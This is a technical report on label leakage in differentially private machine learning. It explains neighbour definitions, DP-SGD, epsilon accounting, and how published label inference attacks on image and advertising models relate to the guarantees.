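# Label Leakage in Differentially Private Training: When an Epsilon Guarantee Does Not Cover the Labels

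## Differential privacy, noisy gradients and secret labels

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a randomised computation can change when one record in its input changes. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and it is now the usual way to state how well a machine-learning model hides its training data. Developers add random noise during training and report a number, epsilon, that bounds what anyone can learn about a single record from the result. A smaller epsilon means a tighter bound. In supervised learning, each record consists of features, which the model takes as input, and a label, which it learns to predict. Sometimes only the label needs to be hidden, and researchers have recovered labels even when the training had a small epsilon.

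Online advertising is the standard example of secret labels. A media platform shows its users a company's advertisements, and the company pays the platform for each resulting sale. The platform knows what each user watched and clicked on but not who bought, because purchases happen on the company's own website. To train a model that predicts purchases, the platform supplies the features and the company supplies the labels, which it may not want the platform to see. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, worked through this case and named disease prediction as another. An insurer may well know a patient's age and the reason for a referral but not whether the biopsy was positive. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, added film ratings on a streaming service and income in a survey that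 already holds the respondents' age and gender.

Labels are also difficult to protect. A developer worried about a sensitive feature can leave it out and accept some loss of accuracy, but supervised learning requires labels. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and adds that models are especially prone to memorise labels, because labels influence the training error more directly than anything else in the record. Labels are easier to protect in one respect, because their owner can delete them once training ends, whereas the model needs features for every prediction.

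### The limit and its two parameters

Let M be a randomised algorithm, such as a whole training run that ends in a model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The formula says that switching from one dataset to its neighbour can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a slack of δ. Suppose that D and D′ differ only in one patient's biopsy result, and let S be the set of outputs for which an attacker answers "positive". The formula then limits how much more often the attacker gives that answer when it is true than when it is false. Because the formula holds for every S, this limit applies to any rule an attacker might use, including rules that nobody has thought of yet.

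The factor e^ε grows fast, from about 1.11 at an epsilon of 0.1 to 2.72 at an epsilon of 1 and 2,981 at an epsilon of 8. If an outcome has a probability of 1% under D′, then, ignoring δ, its probability under D is at most 2.7% at an epsilon of 1. At an epsilon of 8, the formula gives a bound above 100%, so it doesn't limit the probability. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) report in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google, that analysts typically keep epsilon below 1 for simple database statistics, while deep learning practitioners usually accept values up to 10.

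The parameter δ allows for rare failures of the epsilon guarantee. In the worst case that Ponomareva and colleagues describe, an algorithm exposes each record outright with probability δ, so the expected number of exposures in a dataset of n records is δn. With 10,000 records and a δ of one in a million, that number is 0.01. They therefore advise keeping δ far below 1/n.

The definition assumes nothing about what the attacker already knows. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) allows for an attacker who understands the training procedure, has the model's parameters and controls some or even all of the other records. So even an attacker who knows every patient's features and every label but one faces the same limit on what they can learn from the model about the last label.

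### Which datasets are neighbours

The formula does not define which pairs of datasets are neighbours. Somebody has to choose the definition, and that choice determines what the guarantee protects. Here is an invented dataset of three patients.

| Patient | Age | Reason for referral | Biopsy (label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 52 | lump | positive |
| Ben | 61 | scan finding | negative |
| Chloe | 47 | family history | negative |

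Three definitions of "neighbour" are in common use. Applied to Ana's record, they give the following.

| Definition | A neighbour of the dataset above | What the guarantee hides |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a record | Ana's row is missing | Whether Ana is in the data, and everything in the row |
| Replace a record | Ana's row reads: 39, screening, negative | All the values in Ana's row, but not the number of rows |
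| Change one label | Ana's row reads: 52, lump, negative | Ana's biopsy result only |

The last row is label DP, a form of differential privacy in which neighbouring datasets differ only in the label of one example. It treats the features as public and does not protect them.

Both record-level definitions protect the label. Changing Ana's result is one way of replacing Ana's record, so a training run that satisfies DP under replacement also satisfies label DP, with the same epsilon and delta. Under the add-or-remove definition, changing the result takes two steps: removing Ana's record and adding it back with the new result. The label is still protected, but with an epsilon up to twice as large and a larger delta.

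Add-or-remove is nevertheless the popular choice. According to *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025), one reason is that it matches people's requests to opt out of training. Its drawback is that neighbouring datasets differ in size, so the size must also be kept secret. Some analysts avoid this by replacing the record with a blank one, which gives practically the same guarantee. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, warn that most DP software, including the widely used library Opacus, computes epsilon for add-or-remove. A developer who cares about labels may therefore overestimate the protection that epsilon gives them. Other work, such as *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026), uses replacement, as the original 2006 definition did.

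The word "record" also needs defining, because it can mean one training example or, as Ponomareva and colleagues often prefer, everything that one user contributed. Someone who clicked on twenty advertisements has twenty labels in the data, and a guarantee for single examples covers each label separately. An epsilon is therefore incomplete without a definition of neighbours and a unit of protection. NIST, the United States standards agency, has published guidelines to help organisations assess such claims, using the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the database.

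### One step of DP-SGD

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the training program takes a random batch of examples, measures the model's error on them with a loss function, and computes the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. It then adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss. Because the loss compares the model's prediction with the label, an example's gradient depends on its label, often strongly.

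DP-SGD changes what happens between computing the gradients and moving the parameters. Abadi and colleagues published the version that libraries for TensorFlow and PyTorch later took up. The program first computes a separate gradient g_i for each example i in the batch B. It then clips each one to a maximum length C:

$$\bar g_i = g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert_2}\right).$$

Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than C to length C, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter gradients unchanged. Without this cap, a single unusual record could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it.

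Next the program sums the clipped gradients, adds a vector z of Gaussian noise and divides by the expected batch size L:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_{i\in B}\bar g_i+z\Big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I).$$

Each coordinate of z has standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. The distribution of z does not depend on the labels. Finally, the program updates the parameters as usual, by subtracting the noisy average times a learning rate.

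Suppose there are 60,000 records and each enters the batch with a probability of 1%, so L is 600. Let C be 1 and σ be 4. If Ana's gradient has length 5, clipping cuts it to 1. Her contribution to the average then has length 1/600, or about 0.0017, while the noise has a standard deviation of 4/600, or about 0.0067, in every direction. In this one step, Ana can add at most a quarter of the noise's standard deviation.

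Abadi and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as differing in one image and its label, so their guarantee covers the label. The training method has barely changed in ten years. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which concerns verifiable private training on older graphics processors, uses the same clipping and noise.

### From one step to a finished model

Training takes thousands of steps, and each one reveals a little more. Under basic composition, the epsilons and deltas of the steps add up. Ten thousand steps with an epsilon of 0.01 each would total 100, which guarantees almost no privacy.

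Better accounting gives much smaller totals. Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant, which tracks the exact shape of the Gaussian noise and uses the fact that each step draws only a random part of the data. For 10,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 4, a sampling rate of 1% and a delta of 10⁻⁵, it yields an epsilon of about 1.26. The best general theorem available at the time gave 9.34 for the same run. Only the proof differs between the two calculations, so a reported epsilon is a proven upper bound, and the true leakage may be well below it.

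The rest of this report also relies on the post-processing rule, under which no computation on the output of a DP algorithm can weaken the guarantee, provided that it does not use the private data again. For DP-SGD, as Ponomareva and colleagues explain, the output is formally the full sequence of noisy gradients. The final parameters and the model's predictions are derived from that sequence, so they inherit its epsilon. A label inference attack is any procedure that guesses training labels from what training reveals. If the attacker starts from the noisy output, the guesses are also post-processing and the same epsilon covers them, regardless of the attacker's method or computing power. The rule applies only after the noise is added, so it does not protect a message that leaves the system before then.

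### What an attacker sees in three settings

In central training, one trusted organisation holds all the records. Outsiders see the final model or only its predictions. An attacker who knows Ana's features can feed them to the model and get a prediction of her label. DP-SGD suits this setting because its proof holds even against an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, which is more than this attacker sees.

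Federated learning keeps records where they are stored, such as on phones or in hospitals. *Differential Privacy* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training round. A central server sends the current model to a selection of clients, each client trains it on local data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates into a new model. The server and anyone who intercepts an update can therefore inspect it. If a client computed its update from a single example, an attacker can often read the label from the gradient of the network's last layer. Whether an epsilon covers such an attack depends on where the noise is added. If the server adds it after averaging, the epsilon applies to the averaged model but not to the individual updates, which the server has already seen without noise. If each client adds noise before sending, the epsilon also covers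 the updates, but accuracy usually falls much more. A common way to avoid this trade-off is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

Split learning suits the platform and the company from the advertising case. The platform holds the features and the lower layers of the network, while the company holds the labels and the upper layers. Before training they match up their records, so both know which user each example belongs to. The platform runs its layers and sends the resulting activations to the company, which finishes the computation, works out the loss, and sends back a gradient so that the platform can improve its own layers. That message contains a separate gradient for each example, so Ana's gradient is not combined with other users' gradients, and the platform knows which one is hers.

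Differential privacy can be defined for split learning by applying its bound to the whole transcript, meaning all the messages the parties exchange, and letting neighbouring datasets differ in one label. Li and colleagues therefore went too far when they concluded that differential privacy does not apply to split learning because it hides a person's contribution to an aggregate and split learning has no aggregate. However, an epsilon computed for a sum of gradients does not carry over to the separate gradients.

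### When an attack succeeds

In *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers under label DP, then attacked them simply by running each model on its own training images. With one training method and an epsilon of only 0.1, the attack got 86.9% of the labels right on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They also cite an attack on split learning in which the exchanged gradients were protected with label DP at an epsilon of 0.5. That attack reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is full recovery.

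When an attack recovers labels despite a differential privacy guarantee, the guarantee may have been false, too weak, or about something else. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ only in Ana's label, which is positive in D and negative in D′, and let p and p′ be the probabilities that the attack answers "positive" after training on each. If the attacker used a message that the DP algorithm did not produce, epsilon does not limit p and p′, so the attack does not contradict the guarantee. If the attacker used the algorithm's output and p exceeds e^ε p′ + δ, with the parameters that hold for a change of label, the guarantee was false because of a mistake in the code or the proof. If p is within this bound, the attack is consistent with the guarantee. Either epsilon is large enough to allow a wide gap between p and p′, or the gap is small and the attack would have answered "positive" whichever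 label Ana's record carried. An accuracy figure such as 86.9% cannot distinguish these two cases, because it comes from a run on the true labels and leaves p′ unknown.

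## What epsilon promises about a single label

Let D and D′ again differ only in Ana's label. The limit epsilon places on an attack on that label depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. The attacker's final confidence also depends on what they believed beforehand.

### A changed label is a replaced record

Under the replacement definition, record-level DP protects the label with the same epsilon and delta, because a changed label is one kind of replaced record. The smallest valid epsilon for labels cannot be higher than the one for whole records, and it may be lower because the two records that are easiest to tell apart may also have different features.

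In *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression trained with noisy gradients, where an attacker may choose one input for the finished model. They proved that the model's prediction on that input can reveal as much about a changed label as all the model's parameters would. They used the relation above to extend this result to record-level DP. A developer who hides the parameters and offers only predictions therefore cannot count on a better epsilon for the label.

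### When epsilon counts a missing record

Under the add-or-remove definition, a label change counts as two steps. Let D₀ be the dataset without Ana. Applying the guarantee once for each step gives

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_0)\in S]+\delta\;\le\; e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

Epsilon doubles, and delta grows by a factor of 1 + e^ε. An epsilon of 1 with a delta of 10⁻⁵ becomes an epsilon of 2 with a delta of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is still a useful guarantee. An epsilon of 8 becomes 16, and the same delta rises to about 0.03.

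A single noisy step shows that the extra privacy loss is real, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose that every record takes part in the step and that the attacker knows all of them except Ana's. The attacker can subtract the other gradients from the noisy sum, which leaves Ana's clipped gradient plus the noise. To find out whether Ana took part, the attacker has to distinguish a vector of length at most C from zero. Finding out her label requires distinguishing the gradient for "positive" from the gradient for "negative". Each has length at most C, but they can be up to 2C apart if they point in opposite directions.

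The noise has a standard deviation of σC, so the two possible centres are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart when the attacker is guessing whether Ana is present, and at most 2/σ when the attacker is guessing her label. If both answers are equally likely, the best test picks the nearer centre and is right with probability Φ(d/2), where d is the distance between the centres in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, the attacker is right at most 69% of the time about Ana's presence and 84% of the time about her label.

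At a delta of 10⁻⁵, this step has an epsilon of about 4.4 for a missing record and 10.0 for a changed label. The second is more than double the first because delta is the same for both, whereas the two-step argument raises delta to about 0.0008. At that larger delta, the exact epsilon for a changed label is 7.7, and doubling gives 8.8. Pradhan and colleagues therefore recommend computing epsilon for replacement directly, with a numerical accountant, instead of doubling the epsilon for a missing record.

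Opposite gradients are normal for binary labels. Suppose a model has a single output, predicts "positive" with probability r, and is trained with the usual logarithmic loss. Its gradient for one example is (r − y)v, where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, and v is a vector that does not depend on the label. The two possible gradients are therefore −(1 − r)v and rv, which always point in opposite directions. If r is 0.3 and v has length 10, their lengths are 7 and 3. With C = 1, clipping shortens both to length 1, so they end up the full 2C apart.

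When Pradhan and colleagues attacked DP-SGD with opposite gradients of length C, they measured more leakage than the add-or-remove epsilon allows, but no more than the replacement epsilon allows. *Learning Privately from Graphs* (2026), which covers training on networks of linked records, cites their work as its reason for choosing replacement.

### Comparing with a run that never saw the label

In *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes*, Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues (2025) offer a definition that keeps the original epsilon. It compares the real training run with a simulator, a hypothetical procedure that receives all the other records in full and Ana's features, but not her label. Training satisfies the definition if some simulator's output probabilities match those of the real run, within a factor of e^ε in either direction and a slack of δ. Kalemaj and colleagues, who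 use the definition in their audits, call it simulation-based DP and describe an equivalent version in which the neighbouring dataset contains Ana's record with a blank label.

Any algorithm with an add-or-remove or replacement guarantee meets this definition with the same epsilon and delta. For add-or-remove, the simulator can ignore Ana's features and train on everyone else's data. For replacement, it can make up a label for Ana and train as usual. In both cases, an attacker could learn nearly as much about Ana's label from a model trained without it.

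This is a sensible guarantee, but it doesn't make the two labels any harder to tell apart. The outputs for "positive" and "negative" can each differ from the simulator's by a factor of e^ε in opposite directions, so they can differ from each other by a factor of e^{2ε}. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that the loss compounds this way in a comparison between two labels.

They also prove that if the chance of a correct guess is b without the model's output, it is at most 1 − f(b) with the output. Here f is the trade-off function, where f(a) is the lowest rate of missed cases that any test can achieve at a false-alarm rate of a. For the noisy step with σ = 1 and a 50% chance beforehand, the limit is 84%, the same as in the direct comparison of the two labels. The simulator changes which epsilon a developer may report for a label without affecting how often an attack on that label can succeed.

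When only epsilon is known, the theorem gives a tighter bound than doubling epsilon. If the add-or-remove epsilon is 1, delta is zero and the attacker starts with an even chance of guessing the label, the theorem caps the attacker's accuracy at 82%. Doubling epsilon to 2 for a label change gives a cap of 88%.

### From epsilon to belief

It is easier to judge an epsilon once it is expressed as a change in what an attacker believes. Bayes' rule says that evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities with the hypothesis true and false. If epsilon holds for a change of label and delta is zero, that ratio is at most e^ε for any output, so

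$$\frac{\Pr[\text{positive}\mid\text{output}]}{\Pr[\text{negative}\mid\text{output}]}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\Pr[\text{positive}]}{\Pr[\text{negative}]} .$$

The prior odds on the right already reflect Ana's features and everything else the attacker knows, including the other records. A positive delta allows rare outputs that break the limit.

The table gives the highest belief in "positive" that an attacker can reach from priors of 50% and 3%. The 3% prior matches the share of clicks in the Criteo advertising data that Kalemaj and colleagues used. The last two columns use the doubled epsilon.

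| Reported epsilon | Prior 50%, epsilon for a label change | Prior 3%, epsilon for a label change | Prior 50%, epsilon for add or remove | Prior 3%, epsilon for add or remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 3.3% | 55.0% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 7.8% | 88.1% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 38.3% | 99.8% | 92.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At an epsilon of 0.1, the attacker learns almost nothing. At an epsilon of 1 for a label change, an attacker who thought a user had a 3% chance of clicking can raise that estimate to at most 7.8%, and should still predict no click. An attacker who started at 50% can reach at most 73.1%, 23 percentage points better than guessing.

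An epsilon of 8 still formally protects the label, but for ordinary binary labels it does little by itself to limit what an attacker can infer. It allows an attacker's belief in a label to rise from 3% to 98.9%. If labels are evenly split and nothing else predicts them, an attack that gets 99.9% of them right is consistent with a valid epsilon of 8. The limit still matters when a positive label is extremely rare. From a prior of 1 in 10,000, belief can rise to 23% at most.

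### Bounds that come directly from the noise

The table's limits apply to every algorithm with the stated epsilon, including those that leak the most. For instance, an algorithm that publishes Ana's label but flips it with probability 26.9% has an epsilon of 1, and an attacker who trusts the published label is right 73.1% of the time. DP-SGD leaks in a different pattern, which a single pair of epsilon and delta describes poorly.

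Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) show in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* how loosely a single epsilon can bound an attacker's success. They used the settings of a large image classifier trained for 2,000 steps, with a noise multiplier of 9.4 and a third of the data in each step. Under these settings, an attacker who tests whether a record was in the data, with a false positive rate of 10%, can detect at most 61% of the records that were. The run's epsilon is about 7.5 at a delta of 10⁻⁵, and someone who knew only that could conclude only that the attacker detects at most 99.95%.

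Gomez and colleagues propose that developers report a different number, μ. No attack can do better than a test between two normal distributions whose means are μ standard deviations apart. For this run, μ is about 1.6, so an attacker who starts at even odds can correctly guess whether a record was present at most 78% of the time. Changing a label can double the distance, as in the single noisy step, which raises the limit to 94%. The attacker would still be wrong at least once in 17 guesses on average, whereas the table's limit for an epsilon of 8 allows as few as one error in 3,000. Gomez and colleagues add that epsilons computed at different deltas are not comparable, because a realistic algorithm with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with an epsilon of 6 at 10⁻⁵.

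Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks*, skip epsilon altogether. They assume an attacker who sees every noisy gradient and knows all the records but one, so that only the unknown record's gradients matter. That record enters each step with a probability of q, the sampling rate, and on average shifts the sum by q times its gradient. Over T steps, two possible versions of the record lie at most 2qC√T apart. Dividing by the noise σC and applying the test from the single step gives

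$$\text{accuracy at even odds}\;\lesssim\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{q\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right).$$

The formula is approximate because it assumes that the record contributes its average share at every step, rather than being sampled at random. Cherubin and colleagues found that it agrees closely with numerical accountants for realistic settings, but they advise against using it when σ is below 1. The formula covers any replacement of a record, and therefore any change of label. For the run of 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and a sampling rate of 1%, whose add-or-remove epsilon is 1.26, it limits the attacker to about 60%. Doubling that epsilon and converting the result to a belief gives 93%.

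Cherubin and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the gradients, the bound is no smaller for an attacker who already knows most of the record and wants only one attribute, because two values of the attribute could produce opposite gradients of length C. So at each training step, their program tries every possible value of the attribute for every record in the batch and measures how far apart the clipped gradients are. On census data, this lowered the limit on guessing a person's age, when the two most revealing values are equally likely, from 56% to 53%. On shopping data, the limit on guessing whether a customer had bought a particular item fell from 57% to 51%.

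Age and the purchase were input features in these experiments, so the low figures don't apply to training labels. The same method would work for a label, but it would reduce the figure less. In a model with a single output, the gradients for the two labels always point in opposite directions, so whenever clipping shortens both, the measured distance between them equals the worst case.

Bounds on reconstruction attacks, in which an attacker tries to recover a whole record, are weakest for binary labels. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, model the attacker as choosing from a list of n candidates. The attacker needs log₂ n bits of information to succeed, which is one bit for a binary label and about twenty for a list of a million. For the earlier example of a single noisy step with σ = 1, the limit 1 − f(b) on the attacker's success rate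 is 0.009% with a million equally likely candidates and 84% with two.

In Hayes and colleagues' experiments on images, the best attack began to work at epsilons between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small colour photographs. A developer who chooses a large epsilon because pictures remain safe at that level can't assume that their labels are safe too. Hayes and colleagues also found that different DP-SGD settings with the same epsilon and delta can allow quite different rates of reconstruction, so the settings are worth publishing.

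In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) prove that the limit 1 − f(b) covers all three attacks in the title, under either definition of neighbours. A developer can therefore choose an acceptable attack success rate and calculate the noise needed. They tested this by fine-tuning a small language model to classify film reviews, allowing attacks a gain of at most 15 percentage points. The method needed less noise than an older one based on Rényi DP, a variant of differential privacy, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

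Epsilons used in practice are often large enough that the method used to bound an attacker's gain matters. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained image generators at an epsilon of 8, which is within the usual range for deep learning. For its 2020 state-level data, the United States Census Bureau released published statistics rather than a trained model, with an epsilon of 10.6 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. Kulynych and colleagues calculated how much that release could improve a guess about one person's attribute in the worst case. The limit is more than 99 percentage points when calculated from epsilon alone, 73 through Rényi DP, and 52 with their own method, enough to raise a guess's accuracy from 24% to 76%.

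## Labels that can be predicted without the training record

An attacker may be able to guess Ana's label from her features, even without a model. If nine in ten patients like Ana have positive biopsies, anyone who knows this has a 90% chance of guessing her result correctly, even if no hospital used her record for training. An attack's accuracy therefore depends on both how well the features predict the label and what training revealed about that person's label. Kalemaj and colleagues describe reporting accuracy without accounting for the features as a common pitfall.

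### Running a model on its own training data

Wu and colleagues call their attack on image classifiers the simple prediction attack. For each training example, it guesses the label that the model predicts, so its accuracy equals the model's accuracy on its training data. These are their results for CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. Test accuracy is the model's accuracy on photographs it did not train on.

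| Training method | Test accuracy, epsilon 1 | Attack accuracy, epsilon 1 | Test accuracy, epsilon 0.1 | Attack accuracy, epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised labels (LP-1ST) | 61.5% | 61.9% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| LP-1ST with an in-domain prior | 75.4% | 75.7% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| LP-1ST with an out-of-domain prior | 89.5% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| PATE-FM | 92.4% | 92.1% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
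| ALIBI | 67.5% | 69.6% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

At an epsilon of 0.1, three of the methods produce models barely better than guessing, and the attack fails too. The two methods with a prior, an advance estimate of each photograph's likely label, still work, and so does the attack. Ghazi and colleagues, who devised these methods, got their priors by using an image model trained without labels to group similar-looking photographs, then taking a noisy count of the labels in each group. If almost all the photographs in a group are of cats, the count will show this even with enough noise to hide any one label.

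In the best case at an epsilon of 0.1, the attack guessed 86.9% of the training photographs' labels correctly, no better than the model's 87.6% on new photographs. The labels of the new photographs played no part in training, so the model must have predicted them from the pictures. Across all the CIFAR-10 runs, the largest difference in the attack's favour was 2.1 percentage points. For comparison, an attacker who knew only that a photograph's ten possible labels were equally likely could use an output with an epsilon of 0.1 to raise their chance of a correct guess from 10% to at most 10.9%.

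### Why no epsilon can cap accuracy

Wu and colleagues also proved that a smaller epsilon would not solve the problem. They assume an attacker who has the algorithm's output and all the features, and they measure accuracy as the expected share of training labels that the attacker guesses correctly. They show that any upper limit on this accuracy based only on epsilon and delta must be 100% for all positive values of the two, if it is to hold for every dataset and every attack.

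The proof is short if the attacker also knows the probability of each label given the features. In some datasets the features determine the label completely, so this attacker can work out every label without looking at the output. The same argument applies to record-level DP and to a model that nobody releases.

An attacker who doesn't know how labels relate to features can learn this from the model. Wu and colleagues construct a dataset in which half the records have the feature +1, half have −1, and every label equals its feature. The training algorithm flips each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which satisfies label DP with a delta of zero. The model then predicts the more common noisy label for each feature value.

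At an epsilon of 0.1, each noisy label is correct only 52.5% of the time. But the majority of 100 such labels is correct about 69% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 about 94%. With 10,000 records for each feature value, the majority is wrong less than once in a million runs. At any fixed epsilon above zero, the attack's accuracy approaches 100% as the dataset grows.

Suppose Ana is one of the 10,000 people with the feature +1, and somebody changes her label to −1 before training. Changing one label almost never changes the majority, so the model still predicts +1 for Ana, and the attack gets her label wrong. The attacker learned the rule from the other 9,999 people and applied it to her. The probabilities p and p′ that the attack answers "positive" under her two possible labels are almost equal, as label DP requires, even though the attack is almost perfect on the original data.

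### Advantage over the best guess from the features

Wu and colleagues therefore judge an attack by its advantage, which is its accuracy minus the accuracy of the best guess from the features alone. The best guess picks the most probable label for each example, given its features, and never uses the training labels. They prove that under label DP

$$\text{advantage}\;\le\;1-\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

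which is 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε) when delta is zero.

The proof compares the real training run with one in which a fixed value replaces Ana's label. The altered run's output does not depend on her label, so an attack on it cannot beat the best guess from her features. Label DP limits how much more often the attack can be right about her on the real run. With a delta of zero, two probabilities that satisfy this limit can differ by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is the bound in another form. Averaging over all the records gives the theorem.

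This argument holds only if each label is independent of the other records once its own features are known. If Ana's sister is in the data and the two are likely to have the same result, the altered run still contains evidence about Ana's result.

The bound applies to any number of classes and is loose for binary labels. Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, derived the exact gain from seeing a label that an algorithm has flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), a method known as randomised response. If η is the probability that the label is positive, given the features, the gain is

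$$\min(\eta,\,1-\eta)-\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

or zero if this is negative. An optimality proof by Ghazi and colleagues implies that no other algorithm with the same epsilon and a delta of zero allows a larger gain on a binary label. For a label that is as unpredictable as a fair coin, the gain is exactly half of the general bound. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Epsilon | General bound on advantage | Exact gain, label positive with probability 50% | Exact gain, label positive with probability 20% |
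|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 46.2 | 23.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 76.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 |

The attacker can still learn something where the last column shows zero. At an epsilon of 1, the output can raise their belief in a positive label from 20% to 40%, but "negative" is still the better guess. Advantage measures only information that changes a guess, so it can miss a shift in belief about a rare label. For one real dataset, Busa-Fekete and colleagues estimated the average gain at less than a tenth of a percentage point at an epsilon of 1, where the general bound is 46 points.

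The bound also explains the result for CIFAR-10. At an epsilon of 0.1, the individual labels can account for at most 5.0 points of the attack's 86.9% accuracy, so the best guess from the pictures alone must be right at least 81.9% of the time. This is plausible, since Ghazi and colleagues' classifiers trained without privacy reached 95% on new photographs.

Record-level DP gives a stronger guarantee than label DP when the attacker does not know the features. Without the pictures, the best guess for a CIFAR-10 label is right only 10% of the time. Label DP does not protect the pictures, so a model trained with it may reveal them, and an attacker who reconstructs them can then predict the labels. Wu and colleagues prove that record-level DP, under the replacement definition, limits the attacker's gain over the 10% to the same 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε). At an epsilon of 0.1, the attacker's accuracy is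 therefore at most 15%. If the attacker already has the pictures, record-level DP cannot stop them from predicting the labels either.

### The attack on advertising data

CIFAR-10 labels are hardly secret, since anyone can see what is in the photograph. Wu and colleagues also attacked models trained on a million records sampled from Criteo's advertising data, where the label is whether a user clicked. About 97% of users did not. At an epsilon of 2, the attack got about 97% of the labels right by guessing "no click" for nearly everyone, which can be done without a model.

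Wu and colleagues therefore gave the attack behind the 97% figure a weighted score, in which one correctly guessed click counts as much as about 32 correctly guessed non-clicks. Guessing "no click" for everyone then scores 0.5, and a perfect attack scores 1. Nobody knows how well the best guess from the features would score on real data, so they estimated it at 0.676, the highest score any of their models achieved on test records. At epsilons of 2 and below, the attack scored less than this, so its advantage was negative. Even at an epsilon of 8, its advantage was only slightly above zero.

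A negative advantage means that the attacker would have done better with a good click predictor trained on other people's data. It does not prove that every attack on these models would fail. The simple prediction attack is not designed to find traces of individual labels, and Wu and colleagues suspect that a better attack exists. The general bound at an epsilon of 8 is 99.9 points, so it does not rule one out.

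At epsilons of 2 and below, the models resisted the attack, but every one of them predicted clicks worse than a constant forecast of 3% for each user. At an epsilon of 8, several predicted clicks as well as a model trained without privacy, and the simple attack still gained very little.

### Where an AUC of 0.75 came from

*Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the split-learning attack that Wu and colleagues cite, which reached an AUC of 0.75 despite an epsilon of 0.5. Sun, Yang and colleagues also worked with Criteo data.

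In their attack, the advertising platform uses the activations, which it computes from its own features, rather than the gradients that the company sends back. In each batch of 8,192 users, the platform finds the direction in which the activations vary most and scores each user by their distance from the average along that direction. The scores divide the users into two clusters, and because clicks are rare, the platform labels the smaller cluster "click". The activations contain information about the labels only because the company's gradients gradually adjust the platform's layers during training. The company randomised the labels before computing those gradients, so the epsilon of 0.5 covers the activations too.

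Randomised response at this epsilon leaves 62% of labels unchanged. Ranking users by their noisy labels would give an AUC of 0.62, and no attack could do better if the features carried no information about the labels. An attack that reaches 0.75 must therefore use the features.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that the features account for nearly all of the attack's success. Without protection, the attack's AUC was about 0.78, so randomising the labels lowered it by only 0.03. If the attack had depended on each user's own label, flipping 38% of the labels would have lowered the AUC far more. As epsilon changed, the attack's AUC on training users also rose and fell with the full model's AUC on new users, and never exceeded it. A more direct test would be to run the attack on new users. If the AUC stayed near 0.75, those users' own labels could not be the reason.

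Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, tested the role of the features in image classification without differential privacy. They kept the images but regrouped the labels into fewer, more abstract classes, such as odd and even digits, and attacked the activations again. The full models remained about as accurate, but the reported accuracy of the attacks fell sharply. For handwritten digits, the accuracy of an attack that fine-tunes the lower layers on a few labelled examples fell from 93.9% to 18.7%.

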